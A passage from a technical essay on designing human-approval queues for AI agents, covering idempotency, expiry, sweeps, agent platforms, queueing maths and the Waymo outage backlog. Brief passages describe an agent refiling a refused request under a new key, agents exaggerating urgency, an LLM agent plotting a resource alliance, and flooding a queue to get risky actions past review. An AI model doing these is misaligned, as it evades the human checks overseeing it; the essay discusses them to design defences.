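The agent sends the DNS request, and the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the queue saved the request, so it sends the request again, and the queue may now hold two copies. Setting a DNS record to the same value twice is harmless, but a duplicate deployment request is more dangerous because an operator might approve the second copy a day later, after the team has rolled back build 7f3c.

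An idempotency key prevents retries from creating duplicate requests if the software sends the same key, such as `db-move-17/dns-change/v1`, each time. A unique index on the key's column makes the database refuse a second row with that key, and the queue returns the existing request instead. If the key matches but the contents differ, the queue should return an error, or it would silently discard a change such as a corrected address. It is better for software to generate the key, because a model that chose its own could get around a refusal by filing the same request under a new key.

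Agentfield's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the documentation of a commercial agent platform, gives an insurance example in which the approval's ID is based on the claim number. An agent that restarts can therefore look for a pending approval under that ID before it repeats its analysis or files a second request.

Keys that are too broad cause the opposite fault. AbhinaavRamesh reported in *interrupt() calls in parallel tools generate identical IDs, making multi-interrupt resume impossible* that LangGraph gave three simultaneous requests the same ID. The test program asked for permission to draw a circle, a square and a triangle. LangGraph derived each ID from the part of the graph where the request arose, which was the same for all three tools. Because answers are matched to requests by ID, only one of the three answers was kept, and two of the tools could never continue. If an agent asked for the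 DNS change and the deployment in this way, the reply to one could leave the other stuck. AbhinaavRamesh proposed including each request's position in the sequence when calculating its ID.

Requests can also be lost when they expire, because many systems delete old rows to save space. If a cleanup program removes the DNS request after 24 hours, the engineers no longer see it and the agent keeps waiting. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) draft, each task can have a time to live, counted from its creation. Once that time has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and then delete it at any time afterward. One example in the draft allows a minute and another an hour, which is plenty for a slow computation but far too short for a request filed on a Friday evening. The server can also set no limit. Developers should check whether the time is counted from a task's creation or its completion,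 because the documentation for MCP's Python software describes the same setting as how long a task stays available after it has finished.

Expiry should therefore change the request's state and send the agent a message. Requests can be deleted months later, and only if they are in a final state. Agentfield handles expiry well by restarting the agent when an approval passes its deadline and giving it the decision "expired". But the agent's program must then handle that decision, and most of Agentfield's own sample code treats anything other than an approval or a request for changes as a refusal. One sample would log an insurance claim that nobody had looked at as "Rejected by reviewer".

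### The holding list and the sweep

Some requests fail every time. The ticketing system might reject the DNS request because its description is too long. The relay could then retry forever and perhaps block the messages behind it. After a fixed number of attempts, say five, the relay should move the request to a holding list, which programmers usually call a dead-letter queue. Requests on that list are still lost if nobody reads it, so the table above treats Held as an unfinished state, with the queue's maintainer as owner and a next check.

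A periodic sweep carries out the checks. It looks for unfinished requests whose time has come and moves each one along:

```
every minute:
    for each unfinished request with next_check <= now:
        begin transaction
        lock the request; skip it if it is no longer due

        if it has an outcome:            # agent hasn't confirmed it
            if attempts < 5:
                attempts = attempts + 1
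                outbox.add(agent, outcome)
            else:
                state = HELD; owner = maintainer
                outbox.add(owner, reminder)

        else if deadline <= now:
            outcome = EXPIRED; state = RETURNING
            owner = maintainer; attempts = 1
            outbox.add(agent, outcome)

        else:
            if state == CLAIMED:         # the lease has lapsed
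                state = OPEN; owner = duty_engineer
            outbox.add(owner, reminder)

        next_check = time of next reminder, retry or deadline
        commit
```

Suppose Maria claimed the DNS request at 14:00, left to deal with an outage and never came back. At 14:30 the sweep finds the lapsed lease, reopens the request and reminds the engineer on duty. If nobody has answered by the deadline, the sweep tells the agent that the request has expired, and repeats the notice until the agent confirms receipt. The notice should mention that someone had claimed the request, because Maria may have changed the DNS record without reporting it.

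The lock matters because an engineer might renew her lease while the sweep is running. Like the agent, the sweep writes its messages to the outbox so that, if there is a crash, the change of state and the message about it are either both saved or both lost.

Render recommends a narrower version, a scheduled job that looks for approved requests with no matching completion. The fuller sweep also catches lapsed claims and missed deadlines. If the sweep stops running, every protection in this design stops too. The sweep should therefore record the time of each run, and a separate monitor should alert someone when the last run is more than a few minutes old.

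### How current tools handle a long wait

Few teams build all of this from scratch. LangGraph pauses agents directly, while Temporal runs durable workflows of any kind. Apache Airflow, which schedules chains of data-processing jobs, has added human review for agents, described in its *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*. MCP specifies the messages for handling a long wait but leaves storage to whoever builds the server.

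| Tool | During the wait | How the answer arrives | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | A component called a checkpointer saves the agent's state | A program resumes the run under the same thread ID | The run waits indefinitely |
| Temporal | The workflow uses no computing resources | Another system sends a message called a Signal | The workflow waits indefinitely, or until a time limit the developer sets |
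| Airflow 3.3 and later | The task sits in the state `awaiting_input` and occupies no worker | The answer puts the task back on the schedule | The task fails once its time limit passes, if it has one |
| MCP Tasks | The task stays on the server, and the agent's side asks about it at intervals | The agent's side reads the task's new status | The server may mark the task as failed and delete it after its time to live |

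All four can preserve a paused agent for days. This meets only half of the no-loss rule, because the agent may be waiting for a person who doesn't know about the request. An indefinite wait in LangGraph or Temporal has no owner and no next check unless the developer adds them. Adding them is fairly easy in Temporal because its timers survive crashes. Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* keeps reminders and escalations in the same audit record as the decisions.

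LangGraph can file duplicate requests when it uses an outside queue, because a resumed run repeats the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step files the DNS request and then pauses, the agent files the request again each time the run resumes. LangChain advises submitting the job in one step, saving its identifier, and pausing in a separate step. When the run resumes, the agent looks up the job and, if the approval is still pending, pauses again without resubmitting it. The checkpointer also has to write to durable storage, such as a database.

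Before version 3.3, Airflow kept the task running throughout the review and checked for an answer every ten seconds by default, so a few slow reviewers could occupy all the workers. The newer design frees the worker by suspending the task, but Apache Airflow warns of a problem if a team upgrades the workers before the server that reviewers use. The old server records the reviewer's answer but never restarts the suspended task, so the agent waits until the time limit, if there is one.

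A team could build its operator queue as an MCP server. The agent would call a tool such as `request_dns_change`, receive a task ID at once, and check the status until an engineer had finished. The status `input_required` is for questions from the tool to the agent's side, and the Model Context Protocol overview suggests it for approvals that the agent's own user can give. In an earlier design, a program that saw this status had to open a connection and keep it open until the entire task ended, which worked badly when people took a long time. The current draft uses short separate calls.

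MCP has no status for a refusal. The server would normally report the task as completed and put the refusal in the result, so an agent that reads only the status could treat the DNS record as changed.

A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, has states closer to those an operator queue needs. A2A's *Life of a Task* separates interrupted states, in which a task waits for somebody, from terminal states, which include `rejected`. One interrupted state, `auth-required`, is for an agent that lacks credentials for another system, as in the DNS example. But the user is expected to respond by supplying the credentials, and the infrastructure team may prefer to make one change itself rather than give the agent access to the DNS account, so an action request would fit better under `input-required`.

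A waiting state helps only if every program passes it on correctly. Corti, whose platform supports A2A, notes that one of its two interfaces reports tasks waiting for authentication as failed, with an explanation in the accompanying message. A program that closes failed tasks without reading the message would abandon a request that somebody could still answer.

### Requests that vanished

Several of the documented losses involve subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. In *Background subagent can get stuck when permission prompt disappears* (2026), a user of the AI code editor Cursor described a subagent that requested permission to run a command. The Allow button disappeared after the user switched a few times between the main conversation and the subagent's. The subagent kept waiting, and the list of agents didn't show that it needed anything.

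Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. They suggested starting the task again in a new chat, or switching to a setting that runs permitted commands without asking, so that there is no approval request to lose. Cursor 3.17 later marked blocked subagents in the list, but the company was still working on the missing prompt. The same user reported that a command had run without any click on Allow. Staff called that a separate and more serious problem and asked for a new report. Its cause is still unknown.

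Another Cursor user described the reverse problem in *Sub-agent approval buttons shown in 3 places*. One approval appeared in three parts of the screen, and after the user clicked the button in one place, it remained in another, where the user might click it again. Every display should read from the same stored request, and the queue should reject a second answer. Airflow rejects an answer from one page if a reviewer has already answered on another.

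In the coding agent opencode, a subagent's permission requests never reached the editor, so the run hung forever. BryceRyan proposed a fix in *fix(opencode): Allowing subagents to send tool permissions through the ACP correctly*. The software would search up the chain of agents until it found one connected to the editor, then send the request through that connection. An automated process closed the proposal in April 2026 because it had gone more than 60 days without an update.

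Reloading a page can hide a request too. In the LangChain forum thread *Steaming interrupt, if unresolved on reload bad state*, michael6 explained that after a reload his application couldn't detect that an agent was waiting for a person. He was considering a second store for pending requests. Someone replied advising against it, because two stores get out of sync, and recommended reading the agent's saved state instead. Microsoft's Agent Framework sends all pending requests again when a workflow resumes from a checkpoint. Each request keeps its ID, so the display can avoid showing it twice.

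A wrong status is harder to notice than a missing button. theorydelta, a guide to faults in agent software, lists a LangGraph bug that was open in February 2026. If one step contained two requests and a person answered the first, the saved state showed no steps left to run, even though the agent was still waiting for an answer to the second. A sweep that relied on this status would stop checking the unanswered request.

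People's replies get lost as well. According to claudekit's copy of the Claude Code release notes, replies that failed to send from the agent list used to disappear. Version 2.1.162 queues them in what is in effect an outbox for the operator and delivers them when the session next starts.

These reports show ways requests disappear, but not how often, because users rarely report the requests that arrive. Users probably also leave many losses unreported, because they have to notice a stuck agent before they can report it.

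## How long requests wait when people are few

Operators can answer a request too late even if the queue never loses it. The agent in the database move needs permission to deploy by 15:00, and whether it gets an answer by then depends mostly on how much other work the operators have.

### Arrival rate, service time and utilisation

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests that agents file per hour. The service time, S, is how long an operator spends on one request, not counting the time it waits. Utilisation, ρ, is the share of the operators' available time that requests take up:

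ρ = λ × S ÷ number of operators

If agents file three requests an hour and each takes ten minutes, a single operator is busy for half of every hour, so utilisation is 50%.

An operator at 90% utilisation has enough time for every request, but requests don't arrive evenly. If three come in together, two of them wait, and the operator can't get back the quiet half-hour before they arrived. With little spare time, each cluster takes long to clear, and the next one often arrives first. The mean wait for a single operator is

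W = S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

This formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently of each other, and that service times are exponential, with many short jobs and a few long ones. The table uses an average of ten minutes per request.

| Utilisation | Requests per hour, one operator | Mean wait, one operator | Mean number waiting, one operator | Mean wait, two operators sharing twice as many requests |
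|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 10 minutes | 0.5 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 4.8 | 40 minutes | 3.2 | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 5.4 | 90 minutes | 8.1 | 43 minutes |
| 95% | 5.7 | 190 minutes | 18.1 | 93 minutes |

Going from 90% to 95% means only about one extra request every three hours, yet the mean wait more than doubles.

When two operators share a list at 90% utilisation, requests wait about 43 minutes on average, even though the pair handles twice as many requests as one operator would. If each kept a separate list, the mean wait would still be 90 minutes, because one operator could be idle while requests piled up for the other.

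Some requests wait much longer than the mean. At 90% utilisation with one operator, about one in ten waits more than 3 hours and 40 minutes. If the agent filed its deployment request at 11:20, there would be about a 10% chance that nobody had opened it by 15:00.

The average number of waiting requests follows from Little's law, L = λ × W, where L is that number, λ is the arrival rate and W is the average wait. At 90% utilisation, 5.4 requests an hour times a wait of 1.5 hours gives 8.1 requests. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and service times, as long as the queue neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. A team can therefore estimate its average wait without timing requests. If 40 requests are waiting on average and agents file five an hour, the average wait is eight hours. The estimate is too low if the software has dropped requests from the list, because they aren't counted.

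Once utilisation passes 100%, there is no stable average wait. Suppose agents file eight requests an hour and the operator can handle six. The backlog grows by two an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour shift. If the arrival rate drops to five an hour the next day, the backlog shrinks by only one request an hour and takes two full shifts to clear. If agents also work at night and file just one request an hour during the 16 hours when nobody is on duty, another 16 are waiting in the morning.

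The wait also depends on how much service times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula that multiplies the wait above by (1 + c²) ÷ 2, where c² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. For exponential service times, c² is 1. If every request took exactly ten minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait at 90% utilisation would fall from 90 minutes to 45.

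Suppose instead that four requests in five are approvals that take two minutes, and the fifth is a job like the DNS change that takes 42. The average is still ten minutes, but at 90% utilisation the mean wait rises to 160 minutes, even for a two-minute approval. Separate priority classes can shorten the wait for approvals by making other requests wait longer. Complete requests also help, because operators then avoid the occasional long search for missing facts.

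### When many agents ask at once

Requests from agents often violate the assumption that they arrive independently. The agents may share a model, a password, a network and a set of rules, so one fault can make many of them ask for help at the same moment.

Suppose someone changes the password to a shared test system at 10:00, and 30 agents each file a request for access. At ten minutes per request, the operator needs five hours to answer them all. The average wait is 145 minutes, and the last agent waits 290. Yet the 30 requests fill only 62.5% of an eight-hour shift. A team that planned its staffing from daily totals would have expected a mean wait of about 17 minutes, which is what the single-operator formula gives at that utilisation.

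The Kingman approximation, which Bartolucci and Vivo also describe, allows for uneven arrivals. It replaces the factor (1 + c²) ÷ 2 with (a² + c²) ÷ 2, where a² measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary. Independent arrivals have an a² of 1. An a² of 5 would triple the wait at 90% utilisation from 90 minutes to 270. The approximation is most accurate near full load, and a team has to measure a² from its own records.

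But no formula of this kind accounts for the 30 requests having one solution. An operator who notices the common cause can update the password once and answer every agent. The queue software should therefore group requests with the same error from the same system. Otherwise the operator may open them one at a time and not see the pattern until the fifth or sixth.

Agents that stop working while they wait limit the backlog. If 20 agents have one request each, no more than 20 requests can be open, but all 20 agents are idle. If agents carry on with other work, or a scheduler starts new ones in their place, the backlog can keep growing.

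### The Waymo backlog

The robotaxi company Waymo had such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. This is a form of approval request, because the car can drive on by itself. A team that Waymo calls "fleet response" answers the cars' questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

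Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company eventually paused its service and told cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were, how many people were answering them or how long the delays lasted.

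More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes during the disruption, according to city figures in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page from the county transportation authority (SFCTA) about a hearing the following March. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. These figures cover the whole event, so the backlog of requests may not explain all of them. At the hearing, Waymo blamed its slow responses on a surge in requests for remote help but declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars.

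Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the rule for when a car requests confirmation was also part of the operation. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. A rule that produces a manageable number of requests from a small fleet can overwhelm the same kind of team when the fleet is large and the outage is widespread.

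The requests also depended on one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a commentary noting that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who treated each car as a separate case might clear one to move while another still blocked it. The database move has a similar dependency, since the DNS change has to wait for the deployment.

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests to people. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems. Sending fewer requests shortens waits, but it also means people check fewer of the cars' decisions during an unusual event, when the cars' judgement may be least reliable.

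### Asking less when the queue is long

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, turn that conflict into a mathematical problem. In their model, an AI system gives each arriving task a risk score. It then handles the task itself or sends it to a team of people, which the paper calls escalation. The best policy is to ask a person when

expected cost of an AI error ≥ cost of the review + cost of the extra delay

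The simpler decision rule for acting or asking leaves out the last term. One more request adds little delay when the operator is idle, but when the queue is long, it makes later requests wait longer too. The AI should then ask only about riskier tasks.

The earlier deployment figures were 10 minutes of staff time for a review and 300 for a failure, so the agent should ask if its chance of being wrong exceeds 3.3%. Suppose the review would also make nine later requests wait ten minutes longer each, and count each minute of waiting as a tenth of a minute of staff time. Asking then uses the equivalent of 19 staff minutes instead of 10, which raises the threshold to 6.3%. An agent with a 5% risk of failure would ask when the queue was quiet but go ahead without a review when it was this busy, if policy allowed it.

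When an AI is less reliable, its errors do more harm, which favours asking about more tasks. But it will also need more help soon, which makes the reviewers' time more valuable and favours saving it. To prove that the threshold for asking should fall, Wang and Rachev have to assume that the increase in harm from errors outweighs the increase in harm from delay. They think this is typical where an error is far more harmful than a wait, as in health care or fraud detection.

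No threshold can fix the queue if the tasks that people must see for safety arrive faster than the team can handle them. The company then has to hire people, take on less work, or accept either unsafe decisions or an endless backlog. Many agent requests are compulsory. An agent without access can't make the DNS change however long the queue is, and the policy on deployments still applies on busy days. In the earlier example, eight requests arrive an hour and the operator can handle six. If three of the eight are optional and the agents stop filing them, the operator can cope with the remaining five, and the mean wait is 50 minutes. If seven are compulsory, changing the threshold can't stabilise the queue.

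Wang and Rachev tested their policy in a simulation of content moderation, with ten tasks a minute and five reviewers who could each handle 1.2 a minute. (The paper gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers at that rate could handle only 6.) The average cost was 58.4 under a fixed threshold and 27.0 under a policy that responded only to the backlog. Also responding to the AI's reliability lowered the average cost only slightly further, to 26.1, but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

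The comparison probably overstates the advantage of both flexible policies. Wang and Rachev attribute the fixed threshold's poor result partly to massive queues during bursts, but its average queue was only 0.22 tasks, compared with about six under the other policies. The fixed threshold seems to have sent people too little work, so a better-chosen one might have done nearly as well as the flexible policies.

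The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or tire, that the harm from errors is known, and that the software can detect when the AI has become less reliable. The risk score must also reflect actual risk, because an overconfident agent would skip requests it should have filed, especially when the queue is long.

If the threshold rises with the backlog, anyone able to flood the queue with harmless requests could also get a dangerous action through without review. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that attackers who learn where a fixed threshold lies can aim just below it, and they suggest making some checks random. A simpler protection is to exempt named actions, such as production deployments, from any threshold that changes with the load.

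### Refusing when the answer would come too late

A system can refuse any action that nobody has approved in time, instead of asking less often. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes this as part of a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run. Each type of request that needs a person has a reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo the action before its consequences build up. If no operator can respond within the window, the system denies the action. Allowing it would remove the human check whenever operators were busiest.

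Besanson's example is an agent that buys goods. Any order of €50,000 or more goes to a purchasing manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the software refuses the order.

Besanson tests whether a team is large enough by comparing its average wait with the window, using the standard formula for several operators who share a queue. This is a weak test, because many requests can miss the window even when the average meets it. With one operator, ten-minute reviews and 50% utilisation, the average wait is 600 seconds, which just meets the window, but about 30% of requests would wait longer than that before review began. The decision also has to come within the window, and about 61% of requests would miss it once review time is included. Removing expired requests from the queue would lower that share, but it would still be far too high.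 A team should therefore set and measure a target such as "95% of requests get a decision within the window".

Treating an unanswered request as refused is safe only if doing nothing is safe. The deployment can wait safely because the old version keeps running. But a robotaxi that stays put because nobody has answered may block an ambulance, and a delay in shutting off a hacked account gives the attacker more time. Such requests need a different default, perhaps a limited action that the agent may take without approval, like suspending the account until a person reviews it.

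Refusals can also add requests to the queue later. The agent in the database move will file a new deployment request the next day, and so will every other agent whose request expired. If the software counted these requests as refused instead of expired, a shortage of operators would look like strict reviewing.

Besanson also recommends telling agents the rules in advance so that they propose fewer actions that need approval. He argues that when a queue is saturated, halving the number of requests this way helps more than adding operators, but this isn't true of a very small team. With one operator at 90% utilisation, halving the requests cuts the mean wait from 90 minutes to about 8, while adding a second operator cuts it to about 2.5. One more person makes much less difference in a large team, so the advice makes more sense there. Changing an agent's instructions also costs far less than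 a salary.

The formula in *SARC* assumes independent arrivals and exponential service times, so it would underestimate the wait in a surge like Waymo's. Besanson evaluated the design on an artificial purchasing task, which tests whether the software enforces its rules but does not measure how quickly real managers answer.

### When AI shortens the wait, and when it lengthens it

Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that can handle each task by hand or, to try to lighten its workload, review an AI draft instead. A draft saves time if it is right. If the reviewer misses an error, the task can come back later as a correction, a complaint or an incident, and the same team has to deal with it.

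In their main example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that slips through, and fixing one takes about 2.3 hours on average. The AI route therefore averages 0.85 hours per task, 15% less than working by hand, but its times vary much more, with c² rising from 0.10 to 1.25.

Whether AI shortens the wait depends on how busy the team already is. At half load, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. At 90% load, the mean wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI, because the time saved on an average task matters more when the team has little spare capacity. The two waits are equal at about 76% load in this example, and a larger time saving or fewer missed errors would lower that figure.

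AI can also stop a team's backlog from growing if it reduces the total human time per task. Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive each hour and the team can handle only one by hand. With the same figures, the team would have to send at least 61% of the tasks through AI to keep up. If reviews and repairs together took more than an hour per task, no share would be enough, however quickly the AI produced its drafts.

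For an operator queue, the repairs matter most. An operator may approve a faulty deployment in two minutes, but fixing the failure may take five hours of staff time, often from the same people who answer requests. The approval would still look like good work on a dashboard that shows only the average time per approval. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend following tasks after approval and counting the time spent on failures, including time spent by other teams or customers. Their model also predicts that a busy team will check less carefully, even if its members are perfectly rational.

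The example treats the team as a single pool of attention and gives every task the same chance of error. Bartolucci and Vivo chose its numbers for illustration. None of the three models uses records of real operators, so they are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for how long a particular company's requests will wait.

### What spare time costs

Short waits require operators to be idle part of the time, and companies pay for that time. A ten-minute request uses about 11 minutes of paid time at 90% utilisation and 20 minutes at 50%. The extra nine minutes cut the mean wait from 90 minutes to 10, which is worth paying for if a customer or an urgent repair is waiting, but not if the agent has plenty of other work to do. Operators can do other tasks in their idle time as long as they can drop them when a request arrives.

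The consulting firm McKinsey estimates in *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) that human oversight often makes up 70–75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent for customer service in banking, while tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, make up 20–25%. The estimate leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, and McKinsey doesn't explain how it got these numbers. It also notes that tasks such as writing code use far more tokens, so oversight would probably be a smaller share of a coding agent's cost.

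McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review 10–20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If each review took ten minutes, one operator at 80% utilisation could cover 48 runs an hour at a 10% review rate, but only 24 at 20%. The firm advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need a person and reviews are simpler. That would reduce both the arrival rate (λ) and the time per review (S), but a company could get the same reduction by no longer reviewing difficult cases.

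Often only particular people are in short supply. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarised a Financial Times report that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. The report followed several failures of Amazon's shopping site.

Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need senior sign-off. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and none involved code written by AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports this denial alongside internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical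 parts of the site. That phrase could mean a sign-off rule or something milder, so it remains disputed whether the rule exists.

Amazon announced a review requirement after an earlier, separate incident at its cloud division, AWS. According to The Stack, the company said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" but did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers agents.

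The wait depends heavily on who is allowed to review. Suppose 20 engineers each make three AI-assisted changes a day and each review takes ten minutes. That is ten hours of reviewing a day, or half an hour per engineer if any colleague may do it. If only two senior engineers may approve changes, and each can spare four hours a day, the backlog grows by 12 changes a day.

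## Priority order, and why some requests are never reached

When more requests are waiting than operators can take at once, a rule has to determine which comes next. Unless the rule is based on how long each request takes, it can't change the average wait. It only changes which requests wait longer, and some rules leave the same ones waiting every time.

### Four ways to order the list

| Order | The operator takes | What it optimises | Main weakness |
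|---|---|---|---|
| First come | The oldest request | Evenness, because individual waits vary as little as possible | An emergency waits behind trivial questions |
| Fixed classes | The oldest request in the highest class | The wait of the highest class | Lower classes can wait extremely long |
| Deadline | The request due soonest | The worst lateness on the list | When time is short, it can miss deadlines it could have met |
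| Cost of delay ÷ service time | The request with the highest ratio | The total cost of waiting | Somebody has to estimate both numbers |

Deadline order works well when there is time for everything, but when there isn't, it can make more tasks late than necessary. Suppose that at 14:30 an operator has a 42-minute job due at 14:55 and the deployment approval, which takes ten minutes and is due at 15:00. In deadline order, the operator finishes the job at 15:12 and the approval at 15:22, so both are late. If the operator did the approval first, it would be done by 14:40, and only the job would be late, which was unavoidable.

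The ratio rule, often called Smith's rule, can put a less important request first. If each minute of delay has a weight of 10 for a DNS change that takes 42 minutes, and 1 for an approval that takes two, the ratios of weight to duration are 0.24 and 0.5, so the approval goes first. The DNS change then waits two minutes, a weighted delay of 20. In the opposite order, the approval would wait 42 minutes, a weighted delay of 42.

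If delay is equally harmful for every request, the rule becomes "shortest job first", which *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* analyses for broken machines. In the earlier mix of two-minute approvals and 42-minute jobs, every request waited 160 minutes on average at 90% utilisation. When approvals go first, their mean wait falls to 19 minutes, while that of the long jobs rises to 187. The average over all requests falls to about 52 minutes.

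Smith's rule assumes that an agent loses something for every minute it waits, which isn't true of an agent with other work to do. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person. An agent that is missing information can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. They prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal.

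A small example with invented numbers shows why. Each answer takes the operator ten minutes. Agent C is idle, and every ten minutes of delay adds a penalty of 2. Agent A has 20 minutes of other work, after which every ten minutes of delay adds a penalty of 5. The operator should answer C first, because A still gets its answer just as it runs out of work. If agent D, identical to A, joins the queue and C still goes first, either A or D gets its answer ten minutes late, for a penalty of 5. Answering A and D first delays C by 20 minutes, for a penalty of only 4, so C should now go last, even though neither C nor A has changed.

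Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18–31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the cost of delay and the chance that a search will succeed are known. In a real queue, the obvious source for those two figures is the agents.

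### Cobham's formula and the price of a false label

Most queues use something simpler, such as an urgent class and a routine class. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out how long each class waits. Let ρ₁ be the share of the operator's time that urgent requests take up, ρ the total utilisation, and R the average time left on the operator's current job when a new request arrives. Then

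W(urgent) = R ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

W(routine) = R ÷ [(1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ)]

Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*, derive waiting times for urgent and routine requests. An urgent request waits for the current request to finish and for any urgent requests already in line. A routine request waits for the current request, everything already in line, and every urgent request that arrives while it waits. Little's law is used to convert the numbers in line into waiting times. The derivation assumes random arrivals and an operator who finishes one request before starting another.

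In this example, one operator works at 90% utilisation, and service times are exponential with a mean of ten minutes. A new request finds the operator busy nine times in ten, with an average of ten minutes left on the current task, so R is 9 minutes. Of the 5.4 requests an hour, 2 are urgent and 3.4 are routine, so ρ₁ is one third. The last row of the table shows what happens if agents label three of those routine requests as urgent each hour.

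| Labels | Urgent per hour | Routine per hour | Urgent wait | Routine wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first-come order | – | 5.4 in all | – | 90 minutes |
| Accurate | 2 | 3.4 | 13.5 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Three more marked urgent | 5 | 0.4 | 54 minutes | 540 minutes |

The average wait is 90 minutes in every row. When the labels are accurate, operators answer the two real emergencies in under 15 minutes. With the extra labels, the same emergencies wait four times as long, and the few requests that agents still mark as routine wait nine hours.

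An agent gains by exaggerating urgency, since each of the three extra requests now waits 54 minutes instead of 135, but honestly labeled requests wait longer. If every agent exaggerates, every request is marked urgent and the queue is back in first-come order. Letting agents choose the labels can therefore destroy the priority order, even if no single agent exaggerates by much.

A high-priority class can also overflow when nobody exaggerates how urgent their request is. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) simulated an outpatient clinic in which an AI system kept updating each patient's urgency. The "High" group grew from 36 patients to about 178. The paper treats the new labels as correct, but relabeling patients doesn't add doctors to see them. Patients in the "High" group waited 52.2 minutes, compared with 1.1 under fixed rules and a usual clinical target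 of 30. The two waiting times may not describe the same patients, since most of the larger group started in lower classes.

### Who decides what is urgent

Current platforms set urgency from several sources, some of which measure something other than urgency. T-Systems' *Approvals & HITL*, which documents an agent platform, describes a risk score from 0 to 100 for every tool call. A call that scores 40 or more needs review, and one that scores 70 or more also gets a high-priority flag. High risk is a good reason for a careful review but a poor reason for an early one. In a database migration, deleting the old database is the riskiest step, but it could wait a month, while a harmless question about a password may be holding up ten agents.

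Other tools look for urgency in the wording. ClickUp's *Urgency Detector Agent* gives more weight to a support ticket that contains words such as "outage" or "locked out", and also considers error codes and the customer's contract. For its *urgency classifier agent*, a template for sorting tasks, Wrike suggests adding terms such as "P1" and "blocker" to the words that raise a task to High. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field study at Alibaba, includes a prompt instructing a language model to rate a customer's urgency from 1 to 3 based on how the customer writes, and to judge emotion separately.

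These methods were designed for text that people write. An agent can easily put "blocker" in every request, and it may do so without intending to deceive, because the step does block its own task. It can't see the other requests in the queue. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that models differ in how readily they hand decisions to people, so two agents may well label the same problem differently.

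Agents can also compete deliberately. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three language-model agents competed for limited computing time and could pay for guaranteed priority. In its logged reasoning, one agent planned an alliance with a second to use up the cheap hours before the third could. The agents were competing for machines with money at stake, so this is only a hint of how they might treat a human queue. None of this work measures how often agents overstate urgency to an operator.

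Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* gives the decision to the queue's owners. In its example, an automation rule goes through all open security issues each morning. It sends issues with low-risk, reversible fixes to a coding agent and severe issues to an engineer, with a summary.

### Barabási's model of a to-do list

Even when requests are labeled honestly and there is enough time for all the work, some can wait an extremely long time. Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, traced this to the habit of doing the most important task next. In his model, a person keeps a list with a fixed number of tasks, each with a random priority between 0 and 1. At each step, the person does the highest-priority task with probability p and otherwise picks one at random. A new task then replaces the completed one.

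Suppose the list has two places, p is close to 1, and the task left over from the last step has priority 0.1. Nine in ten new tasks have a higher priority, and the person does each of those at once. The person does the old task only when a new one has an even lower priority, and that new task is then left waiting. A leftover task with priority x waits about 1/x steps on average, and the priorities of the leftover tasks keep falling towards zero.

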